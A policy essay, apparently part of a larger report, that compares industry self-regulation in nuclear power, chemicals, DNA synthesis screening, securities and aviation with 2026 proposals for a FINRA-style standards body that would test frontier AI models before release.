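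An industry body's success can also weaken the regulator it depends on. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture in defending plans to reduce the NRC's inspections. By the same reasoning, Congress could treat AI companies' promises as a reason not to create a regulator.

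## Chemicals and DNA synthesis as precedents

The nuclear institute, INPO, had its own inspectors and every American operator as a member, and it worked alongside a regulator that could close plants. Codes in two other industries lacked some of these advantages. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had no outside checks for more than a decade, and economists have since measured how its members behaved. In 2009 companies that make DNA to order agreed on a screening test that works much like a release gate, but customers can still buy from suppliers that do not screen.

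### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt every chemical company, because most of the public did not distinguish one from another. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989 and all had to adopt.

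*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Companies had to carry out certain tasks and employ certain specialists, but did not have to reach any particular level of safety or cleanliness. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices.

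Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to King and Lenox, this was partly because competition law often limits how far competitors can penalise each other for breaking a collective agreement.

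In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group tested the code by telephoning 192 plants owned by members and asking nine questions about policies that the members had promised to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% of the plants responded and that 17% of those answered every question, or about one plant in ten overall. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated its survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

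### Why a careless company might join

A code without checks can attract companies that want its reputation but do not intend to follow it. Economists call this adverse selection, and it happens when outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones.

In a hypothetical example, a careless company gains more from membership because it is at greater risk of lawsuits, campaigns and inspections. Complying properly also costs it more because it has more to fix.

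| Per year | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of membership | $5 million | $12 million |
| Cost of proper compliance | $2 million | $15 million |
| Cost of compliance on paper only | $1 million | $1 million |

If the association checks its members, the careful company gains $3 million by joining, while the careless one would lose $3 million and stays out. If nobody checks, the careless company gains $11 million by joining and doing only the paperwork. Even the careful company can then save $1 million by doing the same, a problem economists call moral hazard.

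Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care had fewer planned government inspections than other chemical companies, and possibly more lenient ones. The effect was too small to lower a plant's overall chance of an inspection.

Poor performers can be good recruits because they have the most to learn from other members. A code that improved them would do more good than one that admitted only companies with clean records, so the important question is whether they improved after joining.

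### Pollution and accidents

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using federally required reports of toxic releases. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

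In 1990 the members were dirtier than comparable companies, and they tended to be in dirtier branches of the industry. This fits adverse selection, but members were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. In the following years they improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. This method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the code did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed it.

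The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the code. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and officials may have turned their attention to those companies.

Comparing members with non-members can mislead in either direction. The programme will look less effective than it was if companies joined because they expected trouble cutting pollution, and more effective if they joined because they were going to cut it anyway. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) gets around this partly by using the fact that a firm joins with all its plants at once. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would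 also bring in its Louisiana plant, where there was no such pressure. Changes at the Louisiana plant are therefore better evidence of what membership does.

In the published study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled three to four years of progress. The method assumes that a company such as Dow cannot use in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. If it can, the estimate wrongly counts that improvement as an effect of the programme, and membership actually raised pollution by more than 15.9%.

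The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they define these serious accidents as work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. A second method, which compared members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size, although even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

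The safety rules were no stricter in form than the pollution rules. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that members had to assess their accident risks, write emergency plans and train their staff, but did not have to reach any set level of safety. The most likely reason for the different results is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that plants follow safety rules out of self-interest. A code can help such companies by setting out how to prevent accidents they already want to avoid.

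Even this benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to data from 1995 to 2010 and found that membership no longer reduced accidents significantly. Either the early members had already made most of the possible gains, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

### After outside certification

By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). In 2002 the association replaced the old codes with a single management system and decided to require outside certification. When the Duke Chronicle reported Lenox's criticisms in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association's spokesman, Terry Yosie, pointed to these changes. From 2005, independent auditors visited members' headquarters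 and plants, and each company had to renew its certificate every three years.

The auditors check whether a company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals, measuring progress and correcting failures, not whether its emissions are below any limit. In a later version of the same study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

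Some companies may have improved between 2002 and 2005 to prepare for the audits, which would make the effect look smaller. Much of the code was also already law, which left less for auditors to achieve. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a weak code by adding audits. The White House accord gives its auditors much the same job. Judging by the chemical industry, such audits may have little effect on harm unless someone also sets a result the company must reach.

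Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others once Responsible Care existed. This helped members, but it also weakened, for chemical companies, one of the pressures that made nuclear operators police each other, because a company that suffers less from its rivals' accidents has less reason to pay for inspecting those rivals.

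### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that build it from a sequence the customer sends. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) credits this episode with drawing considerable attention to screening. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Together they made 80% of synthetic genes at the time, according to the trade publication GEN.

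ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* describes a protocol under which member companies compare the full sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and check who the customer is. They supply genes from regulated pathogens only to government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories that do legitimate research, and refuse any sequence whose closest match is the smallpox virus.

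The protocol has all four parts of a gate. The criterion is a list of pathogens and a rule about customers, and the evidence is the result of the two checks. The supplier decides, and an order that fails does not ship. As with the recombinant DNA guidelines, all this was in writing before any particular order arrived.

Members have a commercial reason to screen less carefully, however, and the consortium does little to stop them. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC noted in 2022 that nobody required a retest afterwards. Researchers who tested suppliers in 2023 found that most, including consortium members, filled orders they should have stopped. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030.

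### The cost of screening and the suppliers outside

Screening requires spending on software and on staff to review flagged orders, and it can delay honest customers. If screening costs an average of $4 an order, that is 4% of the price of a $100 order but 20% of a $20 one, so the burden grows as DNA becomes cheaper. A supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues for uniform rules partly so that careful companies do not lose business this way.

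The consortium's share of the industry depends on how one measures it. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* says the consortium's members make up roughly 80% of the industry. But the consortium had only 23 members in 2022, and Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, count more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Only a small fraction of those suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify.

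The 80% figure is a good measure of how much ordinary trade the consortium covers, but not of how well it stops a determined criminal. If members receive 80% of dangerous orders and catch 90% of those, they stop 72% of all dangerous orders, provided the rejected customers give up. If half of the rejected customers succeed with another supplier, the share stopped falls to 36%. If all of them do, screening stops none, although it may cause some delay.

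Customers may also be able to shop around among suppliers that do screen. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that companies have drawn up their lists of dangerous sequences independently, so one company might accept an order that another would flag. A common list and regular tests would deal with this, but they would not affect suppliers that have no list.

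Zakaria and colleagues point out that many of these suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, do not screen because their governments have not yet considered the matter. A free screening tool or a request from a large customer might be enough to persuade them. AI developers outside an agreement will probably be harder to win over, because they are often direct competitors of those inside it.

### From a voluntary code towards law

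The US government first published guidance on screening DNA synthesis orders in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how government and industry developed the rules in response to events. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences (summarised in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the White House did not publish it until 5 November 2026.

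The new U.S. policy on DNA screening will apply in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a system that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers itself. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

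The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Each machine must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. A comparable rule for downloadable AI models would be much harder to enforce, because users can remove the safeguards.

The policy does not cover private buyers, so suppliers that serve only private customers still have little reason to pay for screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend the rules to the whole market, and NTI wants Congress to combine them.

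Other governments have also moved slowly. Britain's October 2024 guidance asks suppliers to screen but does not require it. The European Commission has put screening into a biotechnology bill that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) describes as "must-pass". Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

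### A release code that covers only some developers

The two codes had different weaknesses, which are easier to see when set beside the new American policy.

| Part of the gate | Responsible Care since 2005 | DNA consortium | US screening policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A working management system | No dangerous sequence without a legitimate customer | The same, with NIST's list |
| Evidence | Outside audit every three years | The supplier's own screening | Screening that NIST verifies and tests |
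| Decision-maker | The company, with an outside auditor for its certificate | The supplier | The supplier, for each order |
| Consequence of failure | Loss of the certificate | The supplier refuses the order | Refusal of the order, and loss of funding for buyers who break the rules |
| Main gap | No required level of pollution or safety | Suppliers outside the consortium | Private buyers |

Responsible Care covered most of the American chemical industry's output, so its main problem was members, who in the early years could do almost nothing and still belong, rather than outsiders. *Policing pollution*, an early study by the Australian Institute of Criminology, concluded that most companies' voluntary compliance may ultimately depend on someone enforcing the code against the free-riding minority. AI agreements have the same weakness. No company has been removed from the Seoul commitments,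 however poor its safety grades.

An AI release code could avoid this by testing developers before they join, retesting them, and publishing the names of those that fail. It would also need to set a passing result, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get weapons advice out of a model. Officials who want to treat members more leniently, as inspectors apparently did in the chemical industry, should base that leniency on test results rather than membership.

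The accident figures suggest that such a code would need the most outside checking where it covers harm to people who are not the companies' customers. AI companies already have good reasons to prevent the theft of their models or damage to their own systems, and might welcome shared advice on both. They have weaker reasons to prevent harm to outsiders, so members are most likely to neglect this part of the code, as chemical companies did with pollution.

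Treating members more strictly would do little to solve the DNA consortium's main problem, and could make it worse by sending more customers to non-members. An AI code aimed at misuse would face the same difficulty, but one aimed at loss of control would not, because a dangerous model cannot move to another developer to avoid a test. If members train 80% of the models that could escape control, and their gate catches 90% of those, it stops 72% of all such models regardless of what non-members do.

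The American DNA policy suggests one way to influence developers that have not joined a code, by regulating their customers. The government could require its agencies and contractors to use only AI models that had passed a common test. Developers that wanted their business would then have a reason to join. The rule would not affect developers that give their models away or sell only to private customers, just as privately funded laboratories can still buy DNA from suppliers that do not screen.

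DNA suppliers that already screen have a commercial interest in a law that makes their competitors do the same. In June 2026 several of them signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter asking for such a law, which the Foundation for American Innovation helped to organise. A voluntary code can therefore create support for a law as well as forestall one. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed the letter. If their companies adopted costly release gates and rivals did not, they would have the same commercial reason to want a law for AI. But the DNA suppliers have been screening since 2009, and the United States still has no law that covers every order.

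## An industry standards body under public supervision

The DNA consortium's main problem is the suppliers that never joined it. Few American stockbrokers can stay outside their industry's own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), because federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them and fines them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and can overrule it, which makes this co-regulation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed something similar for frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to plan a body, but it would have no government agency supervising it and would lack most of the powers that make brokers obey FINRA.

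### How FINRA works

In 1938, Congress let brokers form self-regulatory associations under SEC supervision. Membership was voluntary, but members could give trade discounts only to other members, so staying out was expensive. From the mid-1960s, the SEC directly supervised brokers who chose not to join, until Congress ended that option in 1983. In 2007, the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which now oversees roughly 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 people.

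A new firm must satisfy FINRA on 14 points, including its capital and its supervision of staff, before it can open. FINRA then examines the firm at least once every four years, and more often if it looks risky. It can demand records and testimony, and it can bar from the industry people who refuse. Members pay for this through compulsory fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's income exceeds $1 billion a year.

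In 2021 FINRA fined the share-trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. A fine of that size would hardly trouble a leading AI developer. At its August 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $57 million about every eight hours. FINRA's stronger sanction is expulsion, because an expelled firm can no longer lawfully do business with the public.

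FINRA has to send its proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. This can take up to 240 days, though routine changes take effect at once. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules.

FINRA can still fail under this supervision. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources that certificates of deposit sold by the Texas financier Allen Stanford were a fraud. The staff hesitated, partly because they were unsure whether certificates from an offshore bank counted as securities. The roughly $7 billion scheme collapsed in 2009. An AI body with authority over "frontier models" could make the same mistake with a dangerous system that fell just outside its definition.

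FINRA is also a weaker precedent for release gates than its admirers suggest, because it mostly regulates how brokers behave, not what they sell. A broker may sell shares in a bad company if it describes the risks honestly and the investment suits the customer. The nearest thing to a release gate is a rule that banks organising a public share offering can't start selling until FINRA says it has no objection to the terms on which they are paid. FINRA does not judge whether the company is sound. A body that tested AI models would have to judge the product itself, which is closer to approving a drug.

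### What a voluntary body cannot do

| Power | FINRA | A voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires it | A developer can stay out or leave |
| Money | Compulsory fees | Contributions that a member can stop |
| Access | It can demand records and testimony | It sees what members have agreed to show |
| Rules | The SEC approves them and can change them | The members, or a board they set up, approve them |
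| Punishment | Fines, suspension and exclusion from the business | Publicity, expulsion from the body, and fines if members have agreed to them |

Contracts could fill some of these gaps. Members could agree in advance to inspections, fines, and a year's notice before leaving. But a contract does not bind a developer that never signed it, and the founders have little reason to write one that would hurt them badly.

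A voluntary body is especially vulnerable through its funding. Suppose it costs $300 million a year and three founders split the bill equally. A founder that fails a test and leaves takes a third of the budget with it, and the staff know this when they grade its model. FINRA has thousands of members, and none can stop paying and stay in business, so no single broker has that kind of leverage over it.

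### The voluntary review and the July proposals

The federal government already had a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, outlined in an executive order of 2 June 2026. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes that system as lighter-touch and created with the companies. A president can tell agencies to offer such a review, but without a statute, such an order cannot oblige a private company to submit a model or wait for the result.

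The government soon went beyond the voluntary system. Ten days after the order, it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through export controls. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that the measures were excessive for the safety issues officials had found. A company that declined the review therefore couldn't be sure that officials would leave its model alone.

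Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his alternative on 14 July. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. Independent technical experts would review the models under federal oversight. He wanted industry to provide most of the funding, so that the body could attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing needs.

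According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. That condition would cover developers who had stayed out of the voluntary scheme, but only in the American market, and it would need a law. It would be a full release gate only if the law also delayed the release of models that failed the tests.

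The 30-day review would also start late for risks inside the company. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a review that started 30 days before the announcement would have begun 12 days after staff started using the model.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it in mid-July, but Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not said what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC is an odd choice of supervisor, since its expertise is in securities and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was then a listed company.

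The Treasury plan would have given Wall Street firms a larger role in setting the standards alongside the AI companies, because banks worry about hacking. Banks are large customers who would suffer if a careless release helped attackers, so their interests differ from a developer's. They would be much less useful on dangers that do not threaten banks in particular.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

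Stan reports that the three companies' original plan for a body with federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's retelling of The Information's reporting, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. If this account is right, the companies dropped public supervision because the plan lacked support in the administration, not because they wanted to avoid oversight.

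By late September the working group had a tentative name for the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a list of jobs for it: supporting outside testing before deployment, writing rules for reporting incidents, and setting qualifications for auditors. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) says the Authority would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice. This could be its most useful work, because the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and a common threshold would at least let outsiders compare two companies' decisions.

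The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI, the federal testing centre, already does some testing, but 李 reports that some members doubted CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. If the Authority ran its own tests, the industry would duplicate part of CAISI's work with more money but less independence. Otherwise, the Authority would depend on CAISI or outside evaluators for evidence.

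Meta and most developers of open-weight models would probably not be in the first round of assessments, though they could be included later if their models met capability benchmarks set by the Authority. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-weight developers, who may have no part in writing its standards. This fear has a practical basis, because anyone can test a model whose weights are public, with the safeguards removed, whereas the developer of a hosted model controls how deeply outsiders can examine it. A voluntary body could therefore publish bad results for open models without permission, but would need a founder's cooperation to test that founder's model as thoroughly before release.

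The people under consideration to run the Authority included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June, Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. 李 cautions that the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes would bring experience few others have, but the Authority would set the qualifications for evaluators, including METR, so the founders would need someone else to write that part of the standards.

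### October to December 2026

The White House accord drew much of the attention the Authority might have received. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the accord nor the task force that followed it gives the Authority any official role.

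The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December, or to have published a charter, a membership list or a release test, but its founders' target of the end of the year or early 2027 had not yet passed. The September reports do not specify the result a model would need to pass the gate, and Stan notes that the plan did not set out any enforcement powers.

The delay already affects the accord, because its six signatories have to hire external auditors by 31 December, probably before the Authority has said who qualifies. Once the companies have signed contracts, they will have an interest in standards that their auditors meet.

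Some of the technical work is going ahead elsewhere. On 12 October Britain's AI Security Institute said it would work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stresses risks that now emerge during development itself, and says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements. The Authority could adopt this work so that its initial criteria were not written by its founders alone.

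### The investment banks that volunteered for supervision

The SEC tried voluntary supervision in 2004 with the five largest independent American investment banks. The European Union was about to require that someone supervise each bank's whole group, including the parent company. The SEC had authority over the banks' brokerage arms but not over their parents. It offered to let the brokerage arms use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital they needed if the parents agreed to SEC supervision. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all accepted.

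The banks joined because they preferred the programme to the alternative, much as AI companies might prefer their own standards body to a stricter law. The programme also had some features of a stage gate. It set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets and required the banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through a crisis. The banks supplied the evidence, largely from their own models.

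Bear Stearns was meeting those requirements when it collapsed in March 2008. The SEC's inspector general later found that SEC staff had seen warning signs, including the bank's concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made it reduce the risk. The New York Times reported that the SEC had assigned seven people to examine parent companies with combined assets of more than $4 trillion. In September, after Lehman also failed, SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". He thought it had been flawed from the start because the banks could opt in or out.

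Some of the banks had borrowed even more heavily relative to their capital in the late 1990s, so the common criticism that the 2004 rules let them borrow too much probably goes too far. A bank's freedom to leave also does not explain why the staff failed to act on warnings they already had. Small staffs, reliance on others' models and a formal criterion that a failing bank could meet seem at least as important. The federal review of AI models could have all three weaknesses, and making it compulsory would not fix any of them.

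### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator with full legal power to block a product can fail too. Amodei wants an AI regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which no aircraft maker can avoid. But the FAA has long delegated much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturers, because those employees know the aircraft better and the agency has too few engineers. People now give the same reasons for delegating AI oversight to the industry.

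Boeing's employees did most of this work for the 737 MAX. The plane's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the software as a small change. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of the software and judged the outcome catastrophic. House investigators found that at least four Boeing employees doing delegated work for the FAA knew about this, and found no sign that any had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of such employees who responded reported undue pressure.

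Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, although a jury acquitted the only one charged. The FAA's power to ground the plane was of little use before the crashes, because the people who had the relevant facts worked for Boeing. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own test reports would be in much the same position, even if it could block any model.

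In 2020 Congress changed the system but kept delegation. The FAA now approves the individual employees who do its work, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. The agency must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new feature before it delegates that feature's certification. A similar rule for AI would let developers run routine tests themselves but require outsiders to examine any new kind of ability first. Frontier models gain new abilities so often that the outsiders would still have a lot of work.

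### Who pays, who decides and who gets to look

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think the FINRA model could work for AI. They think its success depends on how its designers settle five questions about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

The article notes that FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry, which makes it harder for members to outvote everyone else. But it also warns of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time. For example, a former official who hopes to work for an AI company next year would count as a public governor without being independent of the industry. Rules about what governors may do before and after their terms would therefore matter as much as the number of seats.

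Their main proposal is to separate three jobs that other plans combine. One organisation, funded without money from AI companies, would define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through the engineering body MLCommons. Evaluation would be separate from both. This makes it harder for a company to use its funding to influence the passing score, while still making companies pay for the testing equipment, which is the expensive part.

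The hardest step may be finding funding that doesn't give the companies influence over the body. Congress could provide the money but could later cut it. A compulsory levy on the companies is a reasonable compromise, because a company gains little influence from a payment it can't withhold or direct. The audit regulator that Congress created after Enron is funded in roughly this way, with most of its money coming from a compulsory fee on listed companies rather than from the accounting firms it inspects.

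A voluntary body's greatest weakness is its access to models. Evaluators currently see models when a company lets them, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. Without guaranteed access, a body can evaluate only what companies allow it to see. But a body with access to every leading developer would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Some of its findings, such as a working method for building a weapon, would also be dangerous to publish. FINRA has never had to deal with these problems, and its openness about rules and penalties may not suit an AI standards body.

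The paper adds that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. A benchmark stops being informative once models reach the top score, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that has changed since it was issued. Even a perfectly independent board would face these problems, which are a reason to retest models after release and to publish how uncertain each result is.

There is less agreement about who should supervise the body. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. ARI, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, wants mandatory standards that a government authority ultimately sets, because developers have backed away from promises they wrote themselves. Both concerns are reasonable, since the June interventions were unpredictable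 and Anthropic did drop its pause commitment. A supervised body could meet ARI's demand if the supervisor had to approve its rules. It could also reduce the danger Gadinis sees if the supervisor could not act on a model without publishing its reasons.

These choices answer different objections to self-regulation:

| Objection | Choice that answers it best | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
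| Developers stay out or leave | A law makes membership a condition of deployment | Models that people download from abroad |
| Companies break promises unnoticed | Guaranteed access, including to models in internal use | Security of the body's own systems |
| A failed test has no effect | Power to hold back a model | Mistaken or political decisions to block one |
| Gates become box-checking | Independent criteria and retesting after release | The weak science of testing |
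| Incumbents write rules for themselves | Neutral money for standards and a public majority on the board | Dependence on industry experts |
| Competition law forbids the agreement | A public agency approves the rules | Pacts that members make outside those rules |

The planned Authority could adopt independent criteria and a public majority on its board without waiting for Congress, so its founders could not blame the government if it launched with neither.

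### What the Constitution allows

Congress could not give the three founders unsupervised power over their competitors. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it let private people govern rivals whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which producers only proposed prices and a government commission decided. FINRA follows the second pattern, and courts have generally accepted it.

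Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, examines whether an AI version of FINRA would also survive constitutional scrutiny. In the abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he sets out a serious case for delegation. He cites the familiar arguments about expertise and speed, and adds that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. But he considers that case incomplete, because audited self-regulation has recurring failures and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

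Recent rulings show what legal problems an AI body might face. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for a private horseracing authority because the agency supervising it had too little power over its rules. Congress then let the agency change the rules itself. Appeals courts accepted that fix but disagreed about whether the authority could also enforce the rules. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

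The *Alpine* ruling complicates the use of a release gate. A body that finds a model dangerous just before launch would want to stop the release immediately, but keeping an American company's only new product off the market is a penalty comparable to expulsion. Congress could give a public agency the power to order a short hold at the body's request and then review the evidence within, say, two weeks. The agency would need staff who understood the tests well enough to dispute them, so Congress would have to build much of the public expertise whose absence was the main reason for delegating the work.
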